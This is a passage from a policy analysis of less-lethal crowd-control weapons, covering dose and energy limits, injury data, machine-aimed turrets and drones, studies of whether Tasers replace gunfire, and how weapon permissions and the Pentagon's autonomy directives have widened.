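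The ICRC's *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement* concludes that no technical line separates these incapacitating drugs from lethal chemical weapons. Tear gas instead irritates the eyes and airways, and Klotz and colleagues give a margin of more than 10,000 for CS, the most common type. The ship's tear-gas turret would therefore be much safer than the Moscow gas at the same level of effect, at least on an open deck.

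### Energy limits for rubber bullets

Officials often measure a projectile's dose by its kinetic energy. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), a review by a doctors' group and a network of civil liberties organisations, traces most guidelines based on kinetic energy to a 1977 US Army pilot study. That study put the threshold for extensive damage at 90 foot-pounds (about 120 joules), but its tests used rubber spheres about an inch wide.

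Small metal pellets show why this limit can mislead. A pellet of a common type of birdshot weighs 0.126 grams and leaves the gun at 365 metres a second, so it carries about 8 joules, less than a tenth of the threshold. But because it is only 3 millimetres wide, its energy per unit of area is about 1.2 million joules per square metre, roughly five times that of the rubber sphere at the threshold, and it pierces skin and eyes much more easily. Police in Indian-controlled Kashmir use unmodified hunting cartridges for crowd control and class them as "less-lethal" when fired from more than 50 metres, although the pellets can still blind people at that distance.

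Swiss authorities considered energy per unit of area when they cleared their rubber projectiles, but they used a limit for the wrong kind of harm, penetration of the eye. According to *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (Fierz, 2024), internal documents set that limit at 60,000 joules per square metre, a figure that a textbook had derived from experiments on the eyes of dead rabbits in the 1960s. At 20 metres, the rubber prisms that Swiss police fire deliver about 39,000, well below the limit.

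A blow can permanently blind an eye without penetrating it, for instance by damaging the retina. The rabbit figure was probably also too high for people. Fierz cites later tests on donated human eyes, which found a 50 per cent risk of rupture at about 36,000 joules per square metre, slightly less than the prism delivers. The Swiss documents themselves put the threshold for irreversible superficial damage, such as a scratched cornea, at 25,000 joules per square metre, and the minimum for irreversible eye damage at 10 joules. At 20 metres the prism exceeds both, the second only slightly, with 10.2 joules.

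Fierz found 36 known eye injuries from such projectiles in Switzerland between 1980 and November 2023. Of the 30 cases found by early May 2023, 11 had led to blindness. The true number of injuries may be higher, because Switzerland has no reporting system and some injured protesters invented cover stories. The Swiss prism stayed below only one of the three limits, the one for penetration, and that limit can't protect people from a blow that blinds them without piercing the eye.

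### Who appears in the injury record

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known review of injuries from rubber bullets and similar projectiles. It includes 26 studies with usable data, published between January 1990 and June 2017. These covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were left with a permanent disability.

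Severity depended heavily on where people were hit. Hits to the head or neck caused about half of the deaths and 83 per cent of the disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused 7 permanent disabilities. Bullets containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities.

The overall death rate of 2.7 per cent depends heavily on which patients the studies included. One series covered 17 people, all of whom had died, and another covered children with head wounds.

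| Studies in the 2017 review | People | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic-bullet patients at a community hospital in Gaza | 612 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Three series from Israel and the Palestinian territories with many severe or fatal wounds | 107 | 36 | 34% |
| The other 22 studies | 1,265 | 16 | 1.3% |
| All 26 studies | 1,984 | 53 | 2.7% |

The disability figure has the same problem, since 154 of the 300 cases come from one study of eye injuries. Haar and colleagues acknowledge that dramatic cases are more likely to be published and that their data can't give a precise rate of injury or death.

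Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO updated the review with 19 studies from 2016 to 2021, which described 2,190 more injured people and 12 deaths, all from metal projectiles. That brought the totals to 4,174 injured and 65 dead. The share with permanent injuries rose from 15 to 43 per cent, but this doesn't mean that rubber bullets became more dangerous, because birdshot in Kashmir injured 1,669 of the 2,190 people and caused most of the eye injuries.

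There are more data on tear gas, but they are even harder to interpret. The figure in the title of Physicians for Human Rights' *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* covers people injured by chemical irritants at protests worldwide since 2015. An earlier review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, could not calculate an injury rate because too little was known about how many people had been exposed. It excluded individual case reports to avoid giving too much weight to the worst injuries.

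### Injury rates and what they leave out

Most people with a bruise from a rubber bullet don't go to hospital, and those who do may not appear in a study. According to an Associated Press report relayed by NCJA, the vast majority of the data in the 2023 study came from people who reached emergency rooms. Rohini Haar, the study's lead author, said the data couldn't be used to estimate total deaths.

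Missing cases affect totals and rates in opposite directions. The total number of injured people is too low, while the death rate among them is usually too high:

recorded death rate = true death rate × (share of deaths recorded) / (share of injured people recorded)

If a weapon killed 0.3 per cent of the people it injured, and researchers learned of 90 per cent of the deaths but only 10 per cent of the injured, they would record a death rate of 2.7 per cent, the same as in the 2017 review. The real figures are unknown, and the recorded rate could instead be too low if a government hid deaths. A regulator who wanted to allow only weapons that killed fewer than 1 per cent of the people they injured therefore couldn't tell from this evidence whether rubber bullets qualified.

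Police records offer a better starting point, because they include many people who did not go to hospital. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies covering 117,789 incidents, mostly in the United States, and weighted each study's injury rate by its number of incidents.

| Type of force | Injured, all studies | Injured, higher-quality studies |
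|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20% | 6% |
| Electric stun weapon | 25% | 27% |
| Baton | 30% | 41% |
| Police dog | 43% | 96% |
| Physical force | 59% | 31% |

These rates cover all injuries, many of them minor, so they cannot be compared with the death rates above. They also vary with the definition of injury. Two studies did not count puncture wounds from stun-weapon probes, and the reported injury rate for stun weapons ranged from 0 to 76 per cent. In most cases, police recorded the injuries. Leaving out the weaker studies reverses the ranking of physical force and batons.

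The review excluded studies of rubber bullets, but one of its sources, covering 2,119 American incidents, found that the risk of injury was more than nine times as high with projectiles such as baton rounds and pepper balls as with all other kinds of force. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that civilians are injured in 40 to 50 per cent of the incidents in which American police use force of any kind.

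Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness from hospital records. Experiments on stun weapons have generally found no significant health risk, but Nielsen and colleagues point out that nearly all used healthy volunteers in safe settings, and that manufacturers funded several. The people police stun on the street may be ill, drunk or on drugs, and may fall on concrete. A regulator would need both kinds of evidence and would have to guess how to combine them.

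### What a machine would have to sense

A law could let machines use crowd-control weapons as long as the risk of serious injury stayed below some limit. To comply, a machine would need to assess how far away people were, how vulnerable they were, whether they could get away and which part of the body it would hit.

Distance is the easiest to measure. With a laser rangefinder, a machine can detect when someone is closer than the 10 to 15 metres that Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO give as the minimum firing distance for sponge rounds. Eight of the studies in the 2017 review linked injuries to firing distance or found that officers had fired from too close, so a machine programmed not to fire at short range could prevent some harm.

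Distance also affects accuracy. Suppose a machine aims at a person's thigh, 0.7 metres above the ground, and its typical vertical error is 1 centimetre for every metre of range. If the person's head is 1.5 to 1.75 metres above the ground, almost no rounds fly at head height at 20 metres, but about 2 per cent do at 40. If the person crouches, lowering their head to between 0.85 and 1.1 metres, about one round in five flies at head height at either distance. A projectile travelling at 70 metres a second takes about 0.3 seconds to cover 20 metres, which is enough time for someone to start ducking after the machine has fired.

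The machine would also need a sound rule about where to aim. Under some guidelines, officers should aim between the collarbone and the hips, while under others they should avoid the upper body and aim at the lower legs. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, a 2026 paper on test dummies, describes a 2008 incident in China in which rubber projectiles to the chest killed two people. American police had trouble following limits on where to aim during the 2020 protests, when officers shot at least 115 people above the collarbone, according to Common Dreams (2020).

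Better sensors and more careful aim can't prevent eye hits from weapons that scatter many projectiles. The Swiss launcher fires 35 prisms that spread over about 4 by 4 metres at its minimum range of 20 metres. If a person's eye sockets together cover 20 square centimetres, each shot has about a 1 in 230 chance of hitting an eye of any given person in that area. A hundred shots, each catching five people, would hit about two eyes on average.

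Vulnerability is much harder to sense. A camera can often detect a small child, but it can't detect asthma, a heart condition or severe short-sightedness, which makes an eye easier to rupture. In the log-normal example, a dose of 2.28 seriously injured 6 per cent of people. The same dose would seriously injure about 43 per cent of people who can tolerate only half as much as the average person. If one person in ten were that frail, this group would suffer almost half of the serious injuries.

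Being trapped raises the risk just as being frail does. The dose of a gas depends on its concentration and on how long people breathe it, so a crowd that takes twice as long to get out receives about twice the dose, and its risk also rises from 6 to 43 per cent. A machine at one end of a street may not detect that police have closed the other end, or that someone else has already fired gas at the same people.

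A cautious designer would set the dose for the most vulnerable person likely to be present. In the same example, keeping serious injuries among ordinary people to 1 per cent means lowering the dose to about 1.56, which still disables 81 per cent of them. Giving the frail the same protection means lowering it to 0.78, which disables only 31 per cent of ordinary people, so a commander who had to hold a gate would have a strong reason to raise the dose.

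## Crowd-control weapons aimed or fired by machines

Police and armies already fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets from machines, though as far as anyone has shown, people still decide whom to hit. With a remotely fired weapon, an officer chooses the target, aims and fires from a distance. With a computer-aimed weapon, the officer chooses a person, and software tracks that person, aims and may time the shot. An autonomous weapon system would also choose the person.

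Under the Pentagon's definitions, a computer-aimed weapon is probably semi-autonomous, but the US directive does not apply to any of the systems below, which belong to a foreign army, police forces and private companies.

| Kind of weapon | Who chooses the person | Real or proposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely fired | A pilot or officer | Pepper-spray drones for American schools, and a Taser drone that the company Axon proposed in 2022 |
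| Computer-aimed | A soldier | The Israeli army's turrets in the West Bank |
| Autonomous | Software | No confirmed case among these systems |
| Unclear | Unknown | Tear-gas drones over Tirana, Albania, in November 2026 |

Published accounts of these systems include no confirmed case of a machine choosing whom to target for crowd control. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because police forces don't always explain how they control their equipment.

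### The turrets in the West Bank

In 2022 the Israeli army mounted two robotic guns on a guard tower above the Al-Arub refugee camp in the occupied West Bank, and placed the same system in the nearby city of Hebron. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. According to the Associated Press story *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022), soldiers inside the tower can follow one person in a crowd and lock the gun onto a specific body part, and the gun fires only after software has assessed distance, wind speed and velocity.

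The army says this lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. More accurate aim would probably prevent some of the head and eye injuries that rubber bullets cause. But the software also delays the shot after the soldier decides to fire. If a protester drops a stone during the delay, force may no longer be necessary, and the soldier would have to notice and stop the gun.

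OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the Hebron gun as tracking and firing at targets autonomously. Michal Mor, chief executive of the gun's maker, Smart Shooter, told the Associated Press that a person always chooses the target and the ammunition. Mor has an interest in saying so, but the news agency's own description matches this account.

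Residents of Al-Arub complained mainly that the guns fired too often and without warning, and had repeatedly covered the hillside in gas. A shopkeeper said people knew not to open their doors or windows. Human control of each shot wouldn't resolve these complaints, because a soldier can also fire too often and without warning. The army said the system would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the Hebron trial, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of an article from the newspaper Haaretz.

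### Tear gas from drones

*À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that Albanian police used drones to drop tear gas on protesters in Tirana for the first time on 28 November, after months of demonstrations against Prime Minister Edi Rama. An opinion article, *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026), claims that Albania is the first country in Europe to use such drones. *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (Pressorg24, 2026), which carries a Ukrainian news agency's report, noted that officials had not yet confirmed the use of drones. It reports that 61 people were hurt in the clashes from all causes, including stones and water cannon.

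One drone came down, and a photograph shows a part labelled with the name of Specrys, an Israeli company that makes tear-gas dispensers for drones. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* reports that the police gave no warning and asks what law or protocol let them gas a crowd that included journalists and passers-by. Drones can give warnings. In August 2026, Turkish police used unarmed drones with loudspeakers to disperse people drinking in public, according to Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026).

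None of these reports establishes how the police controlled the drones in Tirana. A pilot may have watched a video feed and released each canister, or software may have flown the drone to stored coordinates and released the gas there. The second might not count as an autonomous weapon system, because an officer would have chosen the place in advance and the software would not detect or select anyone. A rule against machines choosing people could therefore allow a drone to release gas on everyone in a square.

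### Drones for school shootings

In early June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing a drone armed with its Taser, an electric stun weapon. The company described it as a "non-lethal, remotely-operated TASER drone system" (ADN America, 2022). According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had imagined in a book that the drone would launch automatically when an AI-enabled microphone detected gunfire. Software would thus have launched the drone, and a person would have operated it remotely.

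Nine members of Axon's 13-person AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objects to the company's plan to place drones in advance at possible targets for shootings and surround those places with cameras that would stream live video. The board had earlier considered a narrower proposal in which, according to Input, police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. That drone would have replaced deadly force, whereas the announced plan would also have put weapons and cameras in places that had neither.

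PBS reports that Smith told the Associated Press the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate. Axon then paused the project, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

Another company has since taken a similar idea into schools. Campus Guardian Angel, based in Texas, keeps small drones in boxes at schools, and pilots in Austin fly them. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that a drone can launch within five seconds of someone pressing a panic button. The drone first sounds a siren and broadcasts an order to drop the gun and surrender. If that fails, the pilot uses pepper spray. The drones can also fire pepper balls and ram an attacker at high speed, according to Blad (2026) in Education Week. Blad described the approach as unproven and reported that Deltona High School in Florida,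 which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones for the 2026–27 school year.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the system was in place in three Florida schools and was expected to be working by the end of March. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted at least nine schools due to receive pepper-spray drones, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado.

A company official told WSVN that school shootings typically last about 120 seconds. Most police responses take longer than that, but a pilot who is already watching has time to look at a suspect before using the spray. This check matters because almost all alarms would probably be false. If 1,000 schools had the drones, each had two mistaken alarms a year, and one had a shooting, 2,000 of that year's 2,001 alarms would be false. The person in the corridor would usually be a student, a teacher or a police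 officer, so software that sprayed anyone holding something shaped like a gun would need an extremely low error rate.

### Laws on armed police drones

A legislature worried about armed police drones could ban all weapons on them or only lethal ones. A ban on lethal weapons alone would stop police from mounting a rifle but allow pepper spray, tear gas and Tasers. It would allow them whether a pilot or software chose the target, and whether the drone flew over a hostage-taker or a demonstration. Such a law would not have stopped Albanian police from using drones to tear-gas a crowd.

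A ban on all weapons would be easier for outsiders to check, since a police drone could carry nothing that sprayed, fired or shocked. But it would also rule out the school drones, even though the alternative to them may be a gunfight in a corridor.

One compromise would allow less-lethal weapons on drones only where the law would already let an officer shoot. This is close to the proposal Axon first showed its ethics board. It would cover a gunman in a school but exclude almost all crowd control. Florida has moved towards wider use instead. According to WSVN, its legislature authorised an expansion of the school pilot.

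The choice among these laws depends partly on whether police with a milder weapon fire their guns less often.

### Whether milder weapons replace guns

Police in the United States killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, 97 per cent of them with firearms, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (American Institutes for Research, 2025). Using a non-lethal weapon instead of a gun in one in ten of those shootings could save more than 100 people a year.

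Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, explain why the benefit isn't certain. In their model, an officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of injury to both sides and the chance of discipline, then chooses the option with the least overall burden. A Taser can be less of a burden than a gun, but also less than wrestling with someone or talking to them for 20 minutes. Officers may therefore use it in place of greater force, lesser force or no force. Researchers have called overreliance on the weapon "lazy cop syndrome".

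The economists Ba and Grogger tested this in Chicago. Before March 2010, the city's police issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. The department then gave about 400 to patrol officers. Using data on 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, they compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers, who had carried Tasers throughout. In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained both groups, so Ba and Grogger studied the years after that separately.

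| Incidents per 100 officers per month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants and trainers, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sergeants and trainers, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Before the retraining, use-of-force incidents rose by 0.53 among patrol officers and 0.25 among sergeants. The difference of about 0.28 is an increase of roughly 10 per cent attributable to the Tasers, though it was only marginally significant. After the retraining, the same calculation gives a fall of about 14 per cent.

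Despite that fall, patrol officers were still using slightly more force than before they got Tasers. The estimate is negative because sergeants' use of force had risen by 0.41, and the method assumes that patrol officers' use would otherwise have risen by the same amount. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2010 but may not have done so over the next five years, so the retraining result, though encouraging, is less solid than the headline figure suggests.

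Officers were injured less often per incident after the change, while the injury rate for civilians stayed about the same. Ba and Grogger found no significant change in the use of firearms, but police fired or otherwise used guns in only 733 of the incidents, so the estimate is very imprecise. For the period after the retraining, it is consistent with anything from a fall of more than four-fifths to a rise of about a fifth. Ba's publication list also includes an unexplained request not to cite a paper, apparently the short version on firearms that the two published in 2019. The effect on shootings in Chicago is therefore best treated as unknown.

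Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, ran a trial with the City of London police, who cover London's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017 they randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. Compared with officers on the shifts without a Taser, officers carrying Tasers used force 48 per cent more often, and colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used it 19 per cent more often.

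In 5,981 incidents the officers drew their Tasers nine times and fired them twice, so the increase came from other kinds of force, which could include handcuffing. Ariel and colleagues think that the sight of a weapon made suspects more aggressive and that officers responded in kind, so they recommend hiding the Tasers. The University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, reported six assaults on officers during Taser shifts and three during the others. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if Tasers made no difference.

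The Police Federation, which represents officers, replied that the force had fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job, according to PoliticsHome. That is a fair reason for caution about applying the 48 per cent figure elsewhere. The trial also offers little evidence about replacing guns, because the officers on the comparison shifts were unarmed.

Other evidence suggests that Tasers do replace guns. PoliSciData's *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings* summarises a study that used changes over time in how strictly US appeals courts limited Tasers, and found that fatal police shootings were more common where the courts were stricter. The design is stronger because judges, not police chiefs, made the changes, but there are few appeals courts, and a court that becomes stricter about Tasers may be changing its approach to police force generally. Ba and Grogger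 also describe a training exercise by Sousa and colleagues in which 17 of 32 officers without Tasers drew or fired a gun when they faced a potentially lethal threat, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. Officers might respond differently to a real threat.

Tasers can also fail. An APM Reports investigation carried by WCBE (2019) looked at fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 in which an officer had used a Taser first. In more than 100 of them, the person became more aggressive after the Taser fired. The investigation covered only cases that ended in death, so it can't show how often a Taser prevents a shooting.

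If a milder weapon does replace some gunfire, the deaths avoided can outweigh those from many extra uses of that weapon. Suppose a gunshot kills half the people it hits and a milder weapon kills one in 1,000. Counting only deaths, one avoided shooting offsets almost 500 extra uses. But those extra uses still hurt people, and they avoid no deaths if the police would never have shot. In most countries police do not usually shoot at demonstrators, so tear gas from a drone mostly replaces tear gas from the ground or is used where police would have used no force. In the West Bank, however, B'Tselem (2012), an Israeli human rights group, counted at least 46 Palestinians whom security forces had killed since 2005 by firing live ammunition at stone-throwers. A turret that fired sponge-tipped bullets instead could have saved many of them.

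### The Israeli army's .22 rifle

The army had already tried a milder alternative to its standard rifles, the Ruger, whose 0.22-inch bullets are less powerful than the usual 5.56-millimetre rounds but can still kill. Israeli forces used it early in the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. In 2001, the head of the security department in the army's Operations Directorate wrote that the Ruger could not be considered non-lethal and that soldiers could use it only where live fire was justified (B'Tselem, 2015). The army's chief lawyer ordered the army to stop using the rifle that year, after its bullets had killed several children in Gaza, according to a B'Tselem report reposted by International Solidarity Movement (2009).

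B'Tselem (2009) reported that security forces in the West Bank began firing the rifle again at the end of 2008 to disperse demonstrators, alongside tear gas and rubber-coated metal bullets, and that the army's spokesperson called it a crowd-control measure. In February 2009 a bullet from one of these rifles killed a 14-year-old boy in Hebron. Later that year a Border Police sniper killed Aqel Sror, who had been with a group of stone-throwers, as he ran to help an injured youth. According to B'Tselem's investigation, the sniper was 40 to 50 metres away.

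B'Tselem asked the army's new chief lawyer, Avichai Mandelblit, to stop troops from using the rifle against demonstrators who did not threaten their lives. The IDF Judge Advocate General (2009) replied on 2 July. According to B'Tselem, his position was that the army did not classify the bullets as a means of dispersing demonstrators. The rifle officially counted as live fire again, but troops kept using it on crowds.

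In its 2012 report, B'Tselem gave the following counts for Palestinians killed in the West Bank since 2005:

| Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary live ammunition fired at stone-throwers | At least 46 |
| Rubber-coated metal bullets | 6 |
| Tear-gas canisters fired directly at people | 2 |
| .22 bullets | At least 2 |

The Communist Party of Israel, citing B'Tselem, reported at least four deaths from .22 fire between January and October 2015. In August 2016 a sniper killed Muhammad Abu Hashhash, 19, as he came out of his home in the al-Fawwar refugee camp. That makes at least seven deaths since the .22 rifle's return, including two recorded before 2015. Military rules at the time allowed soldiers to fire the rifle only in mortal danger.

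B'Tselem warned that if the army treated the Ruger as a crowd-control weapon, soldiers would start to see it as non-lethal and use it more, as they had with rubber-coated bullets. The press may have reinforced that impression. +972 Magazine's *How the Israeli army obfuscates its use of live fire against Palestinians* found that two newspapers, citing unnamed sources, used nearly identical phrases to describe Ruger bullets as weaker than live fire.

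The death counts don't establish whether the rifle caused more deaths than it prevented. It may have saved some people if soldiers fired it in place of standard rifles, but if they fired it in place of tear gas, it probably killed people who would have lived. Settling the question would require records of every firing and its circumstances, which neither side has published in full.

When the army introduced the Hebron gun turret, it said it was considering only approved methods of crowd dispersal, which excluded live bullets. That limit rules out .22 rounds only as long as the army classifies them as live.

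### Whether these findings apply to machines

None of the Taser studies involved a machine, so applying them to turrets and drones means asking which causes would survive the change.

As Arkin argued, fear would mostly disappear whether the turret or a remote operator chose the targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they would reduce fear and aim better. If fear drives a large share of police shootings, machines could prevent more deaths than Tasers have.

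A machine would also lack an officer's reluctance to hurt people, and in a crowd that may matter more than its lack of fear. The City of London officers carried Tasers for 400 shifts and fired them twice. If about half of the 5,981 incidents took place on those shifts, they fired once in roughly 1,500 incidents. A machine that wrongly fired in only 1 per cent of the same incidents would have done so about 30 times. Its designers could set a stricter threshold, but someone would have to decide to, whereas an officer holds back without instructions because hurting a stranger is unpleasant and may lead to a disciplinary hearing.

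Ba and Grogger's model suggests that removing the operator from danger would itself increase the use of force. In Chicago, police were injured in 54 per cent of incidents that involved major force short of firearms, such as punches or impact weapons, but in 17 per cent of those that involved Tasers. That difference gave officers a reason to use the Taser. A turret's operator faces almost no risk, and with an autonomous turret nobody has to take time to decide. On this reasoning, remote and autonomous weapons would be used more than Tasers, especially against people who could have been persuaded to leave. The complaints from Al-Arub about frequent gas fit this prediction, but soldiers were also raiding the camp almost every night, so the turrets may not have been the cause.

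Findings about the effect of a visible weapon are harder to apply to machines. Ariel and colleagues suggest that the sight of a Taser provokes some people. A gun on a tower might provoke them more, or it might provoke them less if nobody is nearby to hit back at. Demonstrators might also direct their anger at soldiers or police within reach.

Training may work better on machines than on people. Taser use by Chicago's patrol officers fell by about half after the department retrained them, but much of the force had to be recertified. A software update can raise every turret's threshold for firing overnight and record each firing. An update can also lower the threshold just as quickly, and the people affected may not know of the change.

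An army or police force could settle much of this with a version of the London trial. It could randomly assign a post to officers on some days and to a remote turret on others, then count every use of force as well as injuries per firing. Judged by injuries per firing alone, a turret that caused half as many injuries each time but fired four times as often would look like an improvement, even though it caused twice as many injuries in total.

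## How permitted categories widen and how that can be audited

Category creep is the gradual spread of a permission to targets, places, purposes or effects it did not first cover, or to weapons that people supervise less closely. For example, when Israeli troops began firing a .22 rifle at demonstrators alongside tear gas, they stretched the idea of a crowd-control weapon without anyone changing the rifle's official classification. Experience sometimes justifies a wider permission. Widening is a problem when it happens without a decision, or when officials approve it without evidence that the weapon is as safe in its new use.

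### Five ways a permission can spread

A permission can widen to cover new targets. For example, a base might install a jammer to stop drones that carry explosives, then use it against drones that only take photographs.

A permitted category can widen geographically when a weapon moves or its range grows. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing civilian robots, treats capability as a property of the system but permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot cleared to work alone in a warehouse therefore has no permission to do so in a care home, even though the machine is the same. By the same reasoning, a jammer's safety review for the desert does not cover its use at a base beside an airport.

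A change of purpose can be harder to see, because the equipment may not change. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of an insurgent who disables a self-driving car's crash avoidance and sends it into the gates of a military base. The paper's preferred description is an autonomous car used as an autonomous weapon, not an autonomous weapon in itself. An inventory of weapons would miss the car, so an audit for changes of purpose needs records of how equipment is used as well as records of the equipment itself.

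Creep in effect occurs when each use of a weapon becomes more harmful, for example because a crew turns up a jammer's power or loads a harder projectile. Even if each use stays as mild as before, total harm can grow when people use the weapon more often, as Chicago's patrol officers did at first with Tasers.

Supervision can weaken in small steps. An operator might sit beside one gun, then watch it from a command post, then watch four guns, and finally approve the system's recommendations without checking them.

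If each of ten software updates raised a weapon's rate of wrong engagements by 10 percent over the previous version, the final rate would be about 2.6 times the original, although no single update would look alarming. A reviewer can catch this only by comparing the current weapon with the version that officials last approved, instead of with the previous update.

### The American exemptions in 2012 and 2023

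The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows how written categories change. The table compares the main clauses of the 2012 text and the 2023 revision.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of sites with people | Exempt from senior review if supervised | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere and defends the site over a network | Wider |
| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Also exempt if it defends them over a network | Wider |
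| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel | Wider |
| Limit on targets in supervised defence | No selecting humans as targets | Materiel targets only | Much the same |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not pick new targets if the link fails | No such clause, but an exempt weapon may have no intended autonomous mode | Mixed |
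| Changes to a weapon that senior officials approved | No list of changes that require a new review | New review for substantial changes to algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures | Stricter |
| Finding that a weapon is exempt | No written record required | Written record before formal development and before fielding | Stricter |
| Waiver in an urgent case | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review | Looser |

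The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles has fewer conditions than the older one. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers. The exemption for an uncrewed boat has neither condition, but the boat must be on an operational deployment and the gun must be defending it.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near crewed enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having reviewed the weapon first. A commander who sent the robot forward to start that fight would exceed the exemption, but the same commander would judge whether the robot was there to carry supplies.

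The networked exemption changes who bears the risk. A gun on a ship mainly endangers the people it protects and anyone near them. A launcher 30 kilometres from a base may protect the base better, because an incoming missile may pass the launcher first, but debris may fall on people who gain nothing from the defence. The operator may be far from both the launcher and the base, and the weapon may still fire if its link to the operator fails.

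The 2012 text had a rule about lost links, but only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The text that replaced it still covers a drone designed to choose its own targets whenever it loses contact, because that is an intended autonomous mode, but it may not cover a drone whose designers failed to prevent it from doing so.

Some other edits matter less than they seem to. The revision replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so software can't fill the role. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording is more accurate, because no number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work as anticipated.

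The 2023 text requires officials to know more, adding reviewers' checks on risks to non-targets and on the area of an engagement. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must also verify that a monitoring system is in place to detect changes in its setting, data or use that could make it fail. Weapons must rely on technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. The Pentagon also set up a working group to support the reviews. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one.

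However, the rule on new reviews covers only weapons that the senior officials have already approved. If they have never reviewed a weapon, a modified version needs their review only if it no longer fits an exemption. The ship's gun could receive new software, move from the open sea to a busy harbour and start firing at attacking helicopters as well as missiles. It would probably stay exempt, because helicopters are materiel and the gun would still be defending a crewed ship against sudden attacks. The Navy would have to test the changes, but the senior officials would not have to approve them.

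Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the 2023 changes to the directive "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought they were meant to tell commanders and project managers that they could go ahead, by showing them which criteria to meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". The text best supports Klare's view, since it mostly adds paperwork and testing requirements and loosens the rules mainly by letting more weapons skip senior review.

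### The counter-drone orders of 2026

The Pentagon took a decade to revise the directive, but it has changed its rules on counter-drone systems at American bases three times since December 2025.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first order on 8 December, and the Pentagon announced it in January 2026. Until then, commanders could act against a drone only inside a base's fence line. According to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, the new rules remove that limit, count unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat, and let commanders judge threats from the "totality of circumstances". The secretaries of the military services can decide which sites to protect and can delegate that power to the service chiefs. Trained and certified contractors may operate the counter-drone equipment.

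The guidance gives no maximum distance to replace the fence line, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*, although an Army spokesperson said that commanders were expected to coordinate any action outside the fence. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and made all systems for stopping drones available for consideration.

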